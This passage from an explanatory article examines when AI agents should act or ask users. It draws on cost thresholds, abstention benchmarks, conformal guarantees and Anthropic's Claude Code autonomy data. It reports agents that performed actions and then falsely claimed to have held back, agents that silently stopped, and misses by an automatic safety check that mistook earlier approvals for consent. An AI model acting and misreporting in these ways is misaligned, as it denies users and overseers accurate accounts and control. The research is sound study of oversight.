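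Most prompts included a hint about the accuracy of a simple rule, for example that 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700 got their loans. Comparing cases with different accuracies let the researchers estimate each model's implicit threshold, the accuracy at which it would pass on half of its decisions.

The models were not told what a mistake would cost. Their implicit thresholds on the four everyday tasks ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, which would hand over more than half of their decisions even at perfect accuracy. Under the basic rule, a threshold of 53% implies that a mistake is about twice as bad as a question, and GPT-5-nano's 91% implies that it is about 11 times as bad. Thresholds did not consistently rise or fall with model size. Qwen3.5-9B's was 56% and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B's was 81%, but the larger of the two GPT-5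 models had the lower threshold. If a user's provider switches models, her agent could ask far more or far less often even though her costs haven't changed.

The researchers then removed the hint and used the rate at which each model passed on decisions to infer how accurate it expected to be. In 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%), the inferred accuracy was higher than the actual accuracy. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an inferred accuracy of 80% against an actual 78%. But the inferred figure was 38 points too low for one group of loan applications and 27 points too high for one group of comments, so no single adjustment to the model's threshold could correct both. Mixtral 8x7B had the highest inferred confidence and still passed on most decisions, so a model's confidence doesn't reveal its threshold.

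These confidence figures come from the models' choices, so anything else that changed when the hint disappeared would also affect them. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) measured confidence before letting models abstain, and treated confidence and the policy that turns it into abstention as separate stages.

Asking a model how confident it is doesn't solve either problem. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) raised the penalty for wrong answers and found that models kept answering, which drove their average scores below zero on hard tests. Telling them to use their confidence to avoid the penalty made almost no difference. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) concludes that a model's confidence rating predicts whether it will stand by an answer better than it predicts whether the answer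 is right. A developer should therefore check stated probabilities against outcomes before comparing them with a user's threshold.

### Telling a model the cost ratio

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also told two models that a wrong answer cost four times as much as passing the decision on, which makes the correct threshold 0.75. They counted how often each model made the lower-cost choice.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
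|---|---|---|
| No cost stated, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Cost ratio stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Cost ratio and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the cost ratio in the prompt barely helped Qwen unless it could reason first, but it improved GPT-5-mini by 11 points even at the lowest reasoning setting. Reasoning without the ratio made Qwen's predictions more accurate, but Qwen also passed on fewer decisions, so its choices were no better overall. Even the best results with the ratio stated had 13% to 21% of decisions wrong.

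Training worked much better. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of reading the accuracy from the hint, multiplying the error rate by the cost ratio and comparing the result with 1, the cost of passing the decision on. They tested the model with cost ratios from 2 to 50 and three wordings of the costs on four datasets, one of which, on films, was not used in training. The model made the right choice every time in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and wording, and 98.3% of the time in the other.

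Without the hint, the same model was right about 84% of the time. It still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and tended to set it too high. The 84% overstates the model's ability because a wrong accuracy can still lead to the right choice. At a ratio of 50, for example, the threshold is 0.98, so an accuracy of 70% and one of 85% both mean passing the decision on. At a ratio of 4, where the exact accuracy matters, only 48% to 68% of its choices were right, and guessing would get about half.

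So the training taught the model to apply a threshold but not to estimate how often it is right. The freelancer's assistant usually isn't given an accuracy figure for each invoice. Its developer would have to supply one, for example from the assistant's record on similar invoices.

### Stopping in the middle of a task

These experiments involved a single prediction, but an agent may discover a reason to stop only after several steps. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark released in July, tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. The agent should act in one version of each task. The other version contains a single change that makes acting wrong, such as a missing detail, a failed tool or contradictory records, so the agent should refuse or ask. It gets credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so an agent that always acts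 or always refuses scores zero, and one that acts at random scores at most 25%.

The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%. On average, models handled 80.6% of the tasks they should complete and 59.1% of those they should stop. A model that could complete a task was no more likely to stop correctly in the other version, and newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models were better at acting but worse at stopping than their predecessors. All these models date from spring 2026 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

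Liu and colleagues checked which tools the agent had used as well as its final message, and found a failure that the message alone would not have revealed. In 115 runs (2.6% of those where it should have stopped), the agent took the action and then claimed to have held back. Seven models cancelled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In another 17.8% of runs, the agent did no harm but never told the user that it had stopped.

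In 74% of the failures where the reason to stop appeared during the task, the agent had already seen it and carried on. Agents were also no more careful when the task would change something (they stopped correctly 58.5% of the time) than when it only asked for information (61.8%). Estimating the cost of a mistake helps the user little if the agent ignores the estimate when choosing what to do, so it may be safer to add a separate step that compares the cost with the evidence before every consequential tool call.

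AgentAbstain can't show whether an agent's threshold suits a particular person, because it marks each task as one the agent should either complete or stop, regardless of whom it acts for. An agent could score perfectly and still ask the freelancer about far too many emails.

### When the cost is a phrase or a range

A user may describe a mistake only as "hard to undo". Latif and colleagues built a decision step for voice assistants that can work with such descriptions using fuzzy logic, which treats a phrase as true to a degree. For example, the assistant's confidence in the words it heard counts as fully "high" above 0.8 and partly "high" between 0.6 and 0.8. Written rules then combine the descriptions. Under one rule, the assistant asks a question when the speaker is clearly addressing it, the words are only moderately clear and the action is risky. If two rules are equally strong, the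 assistant follows the more cautious one.

Rough cost estimates are enough when the evidence falls well short of what the action needs. Suppose a voice assistant is 95% sure of the words, 95% sure that they were meant for it and 95% sure of the speaker's authority. If the three are independent, the chance that it is right about all of them is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%. If they aren't, the chance could be anywhere from 85% to 95%. In Latif and colleagues' example, a correct action is worth 1 unit and a question costs 0.3. The assistant then needs to be 85% sure before taking an action if a mistake would cost 1 unit, and 97% sure if it would cost 10. Whether or not the three conditions are independent, it can take the first action and should ask about the second. It should still ask if the second mistake would cost 8 or 12 units instead of 10.

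Even a rough label for risk prevented many serious mistakes. In simulations with only two levels of risk, removing the label multiplied wrong high-risk actions by 65, and on recorded audio it multiplied them by five. But before tuning, the researchers' hand-written rules led to a wrong action in 5.4% of simulated cases and scored worse overall than rules that ignored risk. After software adjusted the boundaries between "low", "medium" and "high", the rate of wrong actions fell to 1.1%. With so few levels, the best policy was to confirm every high-risk action. Latif and colleagues expect tuned rules to matter more when costs come in finer grades, but they leave eliciting such costs to future work.

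A developer can also translate each phrase into a range of cost ratios. Suppose "hard to undo" means a ratio between 50 and 500. The assistant should ask whenever its probability is below 0.98 and act whenever it is above 0.998, since the whole range agrees in those cases. Between them, it can choose the option with the smaller maximum regret, the rule described earlier for choosing when preferences are uncertain. If e is the chance of error, and costs are counted in questions, the maximum regrets are:

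acting: 500e − 1

asking: 1 − 50e

They are equal when e is 1 in 275, so the threshold is 0.996, the same as if the cost ratio were exactly 275, the midpoint of the range. The upper end of the range affects the threshold much more than the lower end does. Reducing the lower end from 50 to 5 hardly changes it, while increasing the upper end from 500 to 5,000 raises it to 0.9996. If the developer can ask the user only one more question, it should be about how bad the mistake could get.

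*Binary Classification with the Maximum Score Model and Linear Programming* (Horowitz and Lee, 2026) uses maximum regret for the reverse problem, in which the costs are known but the evidence doesn't settle which action is right. In one example, an employer decides whether to call an applicant back. The method gives each applicant a range of possible scores, where a positive score favours a callback. If the range includes both positive and negative scores, the employer should take whichever option has the smallest maximum regret, including the option of putting off the decision, which she should choose if it ties for smallest.

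With the freelancer's figures, a doubtful invoice could cost her $50 if the assistant sends it, $20 if it doesn't and 50 cents if it asks, so it should ask. It should again leave an old project folder alone, since doing so could cost her at most 30 cents. The rule gives sensible answers without probabilities, but it treats a slight doubt the same as an even chance, so an agent with well-calibrated probabilities should use them instead.

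### Limiting the questions

Some users would find it easier to say how many questions they will put up with than to estimate the costs of mistakes. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* sets thresholds this way, with separate caps on the share of positive cases and of negative cases that the program may decline to classify. It then searches for the two cut-offs that stay within both caps, without using any costs.

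The results suggest that a little information about costs can make an older method perform almost as well as the new one. With caps of 10% on an abalone dataset, the new method identified 78.2% of the rarer class. The older method, which had one overall cap and treated both errors as equally bad, identified 46.4%. This rose to 77.8% when it treated missing a member of the rarer class as twice as bad as a false alarm. The new method kept more of its advantage when the caps were looser.

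A cap on questions also implies a cost, which changes from day to day. If the freelancer allows five questions a day and all mistakes are about equally costly, the assistant should ask about the five actions most likely to be wrong. On a quiet day, it might ask about an email it is 98% sure of. On a day with 20 doubtful emails, it would send 15 unchecked. That may be acceptable for email filing, but an agent shouldn't delete a folder without asking just because it has used up its questions.

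### What a conformal guarantee covers

*Conformal prediction* offers a guarantee that holds even when a model's probabilities are badly calibrated. Suppose the freelancer has marked a set of past invoices "right" or "wrong". The software scores each invoice by how unlikely the model rated the true label, then finds a cut-off that covers, say, 90% of those scores. For a new invoice, it keeps every label whose score falls within the cut-off. If only "right" remains, the assistant sends the invoice. If both labels remain, or neither does, it asks the freelancer.

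The standard method guarantees that the labels it keeps will include the true one at least 90% of the time, averaged over all invoices. Because most invoices are right, this guarantee can hold even if the method misses nearly every wrong one. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) found this problem on 15 datasets with a rare class. The standard method included the true label for only 30.5% of rare cases, and for under 1% of failures in a truck dataset. A version with a separate cut-off for each class guarantees 90% within each class and averaged 92.2% for the rare one.

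For the freelancer, the per-class guarantee means that, on average, at most one wrong invoice in ten goes out without the agent asking first. It doesn't mean that 90% of the invoices sent are right, or that any particular invoice has a 90% chance of being right. It also doesn't limit what the mistakes cost, so someone still has to choose the percentage with the costs in mind. If 50 of 1,000 invoices are wrong, up to five would go out on average, costing $250. For 50 wrong deletions, the same guarantee would allow up to five lost folders on average, costing $25,000.

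A stricter guarantee needs more recorded mistakes. To let through at most one in 100 wrong actions, the method needs at least 99 past examples of wrong actions. With fewer, it would have to ask every time. The guarantee also requires new cases to resemble the old ones, so it can fail when the freelancer takes on a different kind of client.

Better coverage meant passing many more cases to a person. The per-class method passed on 38.3% of cases, and a more cautious version passed on 71.9%. Singh and colleagues report an average cost of 0.021 per case for the cautious version, which can't include a realistic price for the reviews. At 0.5 per review, one of the prices they tested, the reviews alone would cost 0.36 per case, more than the 0.34 they report for an ordinary threshold with no reviews. Elsewhere they give averages of 0.313 and 0.510 for the same comparison, so it is unclear how much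 the method saves.

### Checking the threshold on past decisions

A developer can check a threshold if the agent records every action it considered, the probability it gave, what it did and what happened afterwards. The steps are to group the actions by stated probability, compare each group with its actual error rate, and calculate what other thresholds would have cost. This is an invented log of 1,000 invoices with a threshold of 0.99:

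| Stated probability | Invoices | What the assistant did | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.995 | 600 | Sent them | 1 |
| 0.99 to 0.995 | 200 | Sent them | 4 |
| Below 0.99 | 200 | Asked | 10 |

The middle group had an error rate of 2%, although the stated probabilities implied 1% at most. Five wrong invoices and 200 questions cost the freelancer $350. With a threshold of 0.995, she would have had one wrong invoice and 400 questions, which would have cost $250, assuming she catches every mistake when asked. The higher threshold would have been cheaper as long as a wrong invoice costs her more than $25, so the developer doesn't need to know whether the true figure is $40 or $80.

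Four errors are weak evidence, however. The true rate in the middle group could plausibly be from about 0.5% to 5%. As a rule of thumb, it takes about 300 actions without an error to be reasonably confident that the error rate is below 1%, and about 30,000 to be confident that it is below 1 in 10,000. No freelancer will delete that many project folders, so a log can't confirm a threshold of 0.9999.

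The log also has gaps, because the outcome of an action is visible only if someone took it. Researchers call this problem *selective labels*. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail, where a court can't observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces the same problem in medicine to a 1983 paper on tests whose accuracy doctors had confirmed only in selected patients. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies a version close to the agent's, in which the outcome is known only for cases whose scores reach a threshold.

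When the assistant asks the freelancer about an invoice, her answer shows whether its proposal was right, provided she reads the request. When it leaves an email unfiled, there is no record of whether its proposed filing was right. Suppose it considers 1,000 emails, files 900 with nine mistakes, and leaves 100 unfiled. Its proposals could have been right anywhere from 89.1% to 99.1% of the time, depending on those 100. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) narrows such a range to a single estimate if the recorded information accounts for which cases have known outcomes and every kind of case had some chance of having one.

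A strict threshold breaks the second condition. As *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) explains, a system that scores an action too low never takes it, so it never sees the outcome or corrects the score. The paper proposes giving every candidate action a minimum chance of going ahead. The assistant could file a random one in 20 of the emails it would normally leave and count each result 20 times. It shouldn't experiment like this with deletions or invoices, but it could ask the freelancer about a random sample of them, including some invoices it would have sent without asking.

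She could also review a sample of the actions the agent did not take and say which she would have wanted. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) does something similar for patients who were treated, so that no one knows how they would have fared otherwise. Experts guess the missing outcomes, and the researchers score those cases separately from the ones with known outcomes. Her guess about an unfiled email is weaker evidence than a client's complaint, so a developer should also keep the two kinds of evidence separate.

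Having a language model review the log would be cheaper, but its judgments may not be stable. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) describes an automated process for labelling the best action at 725 points in agents' tasks. Across three repetitions that differed only in random seed, the label changed at 345 of those points. The paper also describes training a controller to decide when an agent should act, look something up or ask. In 36 of 120 training runs, the controller's decisions improved while its training error got worse, so a developer should judge a threshold by what the agent's decisions cost the user rather than by training error.

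## What happens to an agent's autonomy when the costs are wrong?

An agent that misjudges the cost of a mistake will either take risks its user wouldn't accept or ask her unnecessary questions. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that any departure from the right threshold for asking leaves her worse off. How much worse depends on whether the estimate is too high or too low, and on how risky the agent's proposals usually are.

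### The price of a wrong estimate

Let C be the true cost of an error, Ĉ the agent's estimate of it, k the cost of asking the user a question, and e the chance that an action is wrong. The agent should act without asking when e is below k/C, but it does so when e is below k/Ĉ. The error in the estimate therefore matters only when e is between these two limits. If Ĉ is too low, the agent acts without asking in these cases, which is worse for the user than asking by eC − k on average. If Ĉ is too high, the agent asks, which is worse than acting by k − eC on average.

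The waste is zero at the correct limit and rises in a straight line towards the limit the agent uses, so it forms a triangle on a graph. If the chances of error are spread evenly over this range with density d, the average waste per action is d times the triangle's area:

d × (k²/2C) × (C/Ĉ − 1)²

For the freelance designer, a misdirected invoice costs $50 and a question costs 50 cents. If her assistant's chances of error are spread evenly from 0 to 10%, d is 10.

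| Estimated cost (Ĉ) | Largest chance of error accepted | (C/Ĉ − 1)² | Waste per 1,000 invoices |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 10% | 81 | $2,025 |
| $25 | 2% | 1 | $25 |
| $50 (correct) | 1% | 0 | $0 |
| $100 | 0.5% | 0.25 | $6.25 |
| $500 | 0.1% | 0.81 | $20.25 |

A tenfold underestimate wastes 100 times as much as a tenfold overestimate. An overestimate wastes at most the price of one question per invoice, and here even an infinite estimate would waste only $25. With an underestimate, the agent lets through invoices that each risk a $50 loss. Errors of a factor of two in either direction waste little compared with the $475 per 1,000 invoices that questions and mistakes would cost her even with the correct figure.

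Overconfidence has the same effect as underestimating the cost of a mistake. An agent that is overconfident by four percentage points would waste $400 per 1,000 invoices, as much as if it estimated the cost of a mistake at $10.

Halving the cost estimates did more damage in a simulation by Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, a system that decides whether an agent should act, check its work, try the action in a sandbox or get human approval. The share of 20-step tasks with at least one severe error was 7.0% with unbiased cost estimates and 18.8% with halved ones. Halving the estimated chance of failure instead, which has the same effect on the expected harm that the system calculates, gave 16.6%. The gap between 18.8% and 16.6% probably arises because the system could seek approval only for irreversible actions with an estimated harm of at least 0.55 out of 1, which a halved estimate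 can never reach. These figures count severe errors, whereas the formula also subtracts the questions saved, so the formula shows less damage.

### When overestimates do more damage

The asymmetry depends on the risks being evenly spread. Suppose 990 of 1,000 invoices have a 0.2% chance of being wrong and the other ten have a 5% chance. With the correct cost, the assistant sends the 990 and asks about the ten, for a total of $104. If it estimates the cost at $5, it sends all 1,000 without asking, which costs $124. If it estimates the cost at $500, it asks about all of them, which costs $500. The overestimate now wastes $396, compared with $20 for the underestimate.

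Coding agents may often be in this position, because most of their permission requests are probably for routine commands. Needless questions can also lead people to turn them off. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 reports of file misuse, and in 80 of them users had turned on automatic approval, some to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. A participant in Zhou and colleagues' study said that if they had to check every step, "I'd rather do it myself".

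If the cost of small mistakes, such as those with invoices, is overestimated, the assistant asks too many questions about them. In the example, the freelancer would save $376 by switching off the questions about invoices. But if the switch covers every kind of action, the assistant can also delete project folders without asking, and one mistake there costs her $5,000.

### Using the mean of an uncertain cost

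The freelancer may be able to give only a wide range for a misdirected invoice. A common way to describe such a range is a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the cost follows a bell curve. With a median of $50 and a spread (σ) of 1.5, there is about a two-in-three chance that the cost lies between $11 and $224. A few very bad outcomes pull the mean well above the median:

mean = $50 × exp(1.5²/2) ≈ $154

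If she cares only about her average loss, the assistant should use the mean of C. The expected loss from going ahead is eC for a given C, so averaging over the possible values of C gives e times the mean. Using the mean raises her threshold from 0.99 to about 0.997 and lowers the largest chance of error she should accept from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 308. If she especially dislikes large losses, the threshold should be higher still.

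The earlier method of borrowing cost ratios from other users averages logarithms, which estimates something close to the median, so the assistant should raise the result before using it, here by a factor of about three. The size of the correction depends heavily on the rare bad outcomes. With a spread of 2 instead of 1.5, the mean would be $369. This is another reason to ask her how bad the mistake could get.

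The mean should also be weighted by how likely the assistant is to make each mistake. If half the invoices would cost $20 to misdirect and half would cost $80, the plain average is $50. But if the assistant misdirects the $80 ones three times as often, its average mistake costs $65.

### Small risks in a long task

Suppose an assistant tidies an archive by deleting 200 folders, each with a 1-in-10,000 chance of being the only copy of a $5,000 project. The average loss is $100, and the chance of losing at least one project is about 2% if the risks are independent. If the assistant mistakenly put the cost of a lost project at $500, it would accept a 1-in-1,000 chance for each folder. Deleting 200 folders at that risk would lose the user $1,000 on average, with an 18% chance of losing at least one project.

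As Zhang and colleagues note, average losses add up across steps even when the mistakes are not independent. This alone doesn't justify a stricter threshold, because the burden of answering 200 questions adds up too. But the agent should be stricter if a second loss would hurt more than the first, or if the user can't bear to lose more than a certain total.

*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) simulates a limit on the total exposure created by fifty purchasing agents. Their company could tolerate $250,000 of unrecoverable exposure in a day, and each agent could place orders of up to $50,000. When a price alert made all the agents want to buy at once, every order passed its own check, but the total exceeded the limit in all 300 runs, averaging 2.4 times the limit. Every run stayed within the limit when the agents shared a budget from which each order's likely loss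 after any refund was deducted.

Here too, a charge that was too low was harder to notice than one that was too high. At half the correct charge, 32% of runs exceeded the limit, and nothing in the budget's records showed it. At four times the correct charge, only 5% of the proposed spending went ahead, which a company would notice immediately. Charging orders one by one also failed when the event that triggered the purchases made refunds less likely. In that case, 59% of runs exceeded the limit.

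In the CASEL simulation, by contrast, giving each task a risk budget increased the share of tasks with severe errors from 7.0% to 11.8% for the same amount of computing. Once the budget ran out, the system used its checks on low-risk actions late in the task. The two results are compatible because a budget helps when the total matters and many actions share a cause, but wastes effort when losses add up and the system could have checked the riskiest actions instead.

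Accumulation is becoming more important as people give agents longer tasks. Requests to OpenAI's coding agent Codex for tasks estimated to take eight hours or more rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026, according to company figures reported by The Next Web. Active users grew fivefold over the same period, so the number of these requests per user roughly doubled.

### How a low estimate can sustain itself

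When an agent learns from approvals, a person's brief lapse of attention can cause a lasting error in its cost estimate. Suppose the freelancer has a deadline and approves every invoice without reading it. Her assistant halves its cost estimate after every five approvals in a row, and its chances of error are again spread evenly from 0 to 10%.

| Estimated cost | Largest chance of error accepted | Share of invoices it asks about | Invoices until the next halving |
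|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 1% | 90% | About 6 |
| $25 | 2% | 80% | About 6 |
| $12.50 | 4% | 60% | About 8 |
| $6.25 | 8% | 20% | 25 |
| $3.13 | 16% | None | No more answers |

After about 45 invoices, the assistant stops asking. When the deadline passes, the freelancer is ready to read requests again, but none arrive. Each invoice now costs her $2.50 on average, compared with 47.5 cents under the correct threshold.

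The evidence for the steps of this loop is uneven:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| People check less carefully as requests accumulate | Measured in Anthropic's experiment with paid testers |
| The agent treats approvals as permission to do more | Built into some systems |
| The agent asks less | Measured with invented developers only |
| Fewer answers arrive to correct the estimate | Follows from asking less |
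| The estimate stays too low and causes costly mistakes | Inferred |

Shukla and colleagues describe the second step in their coding agent, Hedwig. For example, after a user approves five changes to one file, Hedwig lowers its threshold for changing that file without asking in later sessions. Hedwig doesn't estimate costs, but lowering the threshold has the same effect as lowering a cost estimate. How far the agent goes wrong depends on its model of the user. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove that small biases in behaviour can, in the worst case, cause arbitrarily large errors in the preferences a system infers. But under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in those preferences grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the user. A better model of the freelancer's attention should therefore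 weaken the loop.

Computer scientists study the fourth step as *apple tasting*, where a learner can find out whether an apple is bad only by tasting it. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2024) proves that a program can learn from this one-sided feedback anything it could learn in the easiest standard setting, where it always sees the right answer afterwards. An agent that asks selectively can therefore still learn, but the proof assumes that the answers it gets are correct, and an approval given without reading the request may be wrong.

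Mistakes can also interrupt the loop. Wu and colleagues found that people became significantly less willing to grant permissions after an agent made a mistake. In the example, the agent would send one invoice in 20 to the wrong client, and clients would soon complain. She would get no such early warning about deletions, because the first mistake may go unnoticed for months and cost her $5,000.

### Trust or fatigue among Claude Code's users

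The largest published dataset on how supervision changes with experience comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, and other agents that use its models. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around ten sessions. A turn is the agent's work between one user message and the next.

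Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's own staff doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. These results are consistent with the agent having earned more trust.

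The same figures could also mean that people pay less attention over time. Someone who has turned off permission requests can stop an unwanted action only by interrupting, so more interruptions don't necessarily mean closer supervision. People also interrupt for other reasons. In Anthropic's sample, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. The study covered only people who had joined since mid-September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions was an unusually heavy user and may have been more trusting from the start.

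Later data from Anthropic show that by June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule letting some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Trust and fatigue probably both contribute to this move away from individual approvals, but neither data set can separate their effects.

A mistake does no less harm when users trust the agent more or have stopped reading its requests, so neither explanation justifies a lower error cost.

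The February study also had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls by agents outside Claude Code, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, a task with 200 tool calls would include 1.6 irreversible ones on average. Nearly half of the calls were in software engineering, where people can often restore earlier versions. An assistant that mainly sends email would have a much higher share of irreversible actions.

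### Remedies and what they cost

A developer can start with a high error cost for irreversible actions and require strong evidence before lowering it. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, asking about all of them would mean eight questions per 1,000 actions, which would cost the freelancer $4. That is worth paying to avoid losing a $5,000 folder, provided the agent can recognise irreversible actions and she reads the questions. In the CASEL simulation, human approval is assumed to remove 96% of errors, but the testers in Anthropic's experiment stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands. For the worst mistakes, waiting or leaving the action undone may be safer than sending another request for approval.

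Caution interferes more with ordinary work when the agent has to judge which actions are dangerous. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automatic check with two stages. The first errs towards blocking, and by itself it stopped 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of real cases in which Claude had overstepped. Adding a second, more careful stage cut the false alarms to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, using the first stage alone is worthwhile only if a missed danger is at least about 780 times as bad as a false alarm. This figure is rough because the miss rates come from only 52 cases.

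In line with the warning in *Let the Agent Do It?*, another remedy is never to lower a cost estimate because of approvals alone. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests automatically approving web searches for a user who always approves them. That is reasonable for searches, which rarely do harm, but risky as a general rule. Anthropic's automatic check has a similar weakness. In most of the misses examined, it detected the danger but mistook something the user had said or approved earlier for consent.

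Keeping a high cost estimate wastes money for users whose mistakes cost little. Suppose a misdirected invoice costs either $10 or $50, and the assistant must choose one figure. If the risk of misdirecting an invoice is spread evenly from 0 to 10%, wrongly keeping the estimate at $50 wastes an average of 8 cents per invoice, while wrongly lowering it to $10 wastes 40 cents. The assistant should therefore keep the higher figure unless it is more than 83% sure of the lower one. It can lower the estimate sooner if the user says directly that such mistakes don't matter much to her.

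An assistant can keep getting some answers by occasionally asking before an action it would otherwise take on its own. If it asks about a random one in 20 of the invoices it would otherwise send, the cost is 2.5 cents an invoice. *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) uses a similar random check in a program that learns when to consult an expert and when a cheaper rule will do. The program runs a separate check for each kind of action the rule suggests, because some kinds are much more common than others. An assistant should likewise keep its checks on deletions separate from its checks on email.

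Random requests for approval are slow to correct an estimate of a mistake's cost that is too low. If one invoice in 20 is wrong and the assistant asks a careful freelancer to approve a random one in 20, she will refuse only about one invoice in 400. The assistant would learn more by asking whether she would still answer 20 questions to prevent one misdirected invoice. It should ask rarely, so that she has a reason to read the question.

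Old permissions can also expire. The taxonomy by Wang and colleagues includes cases where authority granted for one purpose gradually extends to others, and Yan cites an evaluation with simulated users in which a rule that suited one case didn't always fit a later one. Claude Code's automatic mode suspends rules broad enough to let almost any program run, but keeps narrow ones such as permission to format code. The broad rules apply again if the user leaves that mode.

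Renewals take up the user's time, and she can end up approving them without reading them. Renewing 30 permissions every month would cost the freelancer $180 a year, while renewing only the five that cover irreversible actions, twice a year, would cost her $5. Her assistant could also ask for a renewal when her circumstances change, such as when she takes on a client whose invoices must not be lost or misdirected.
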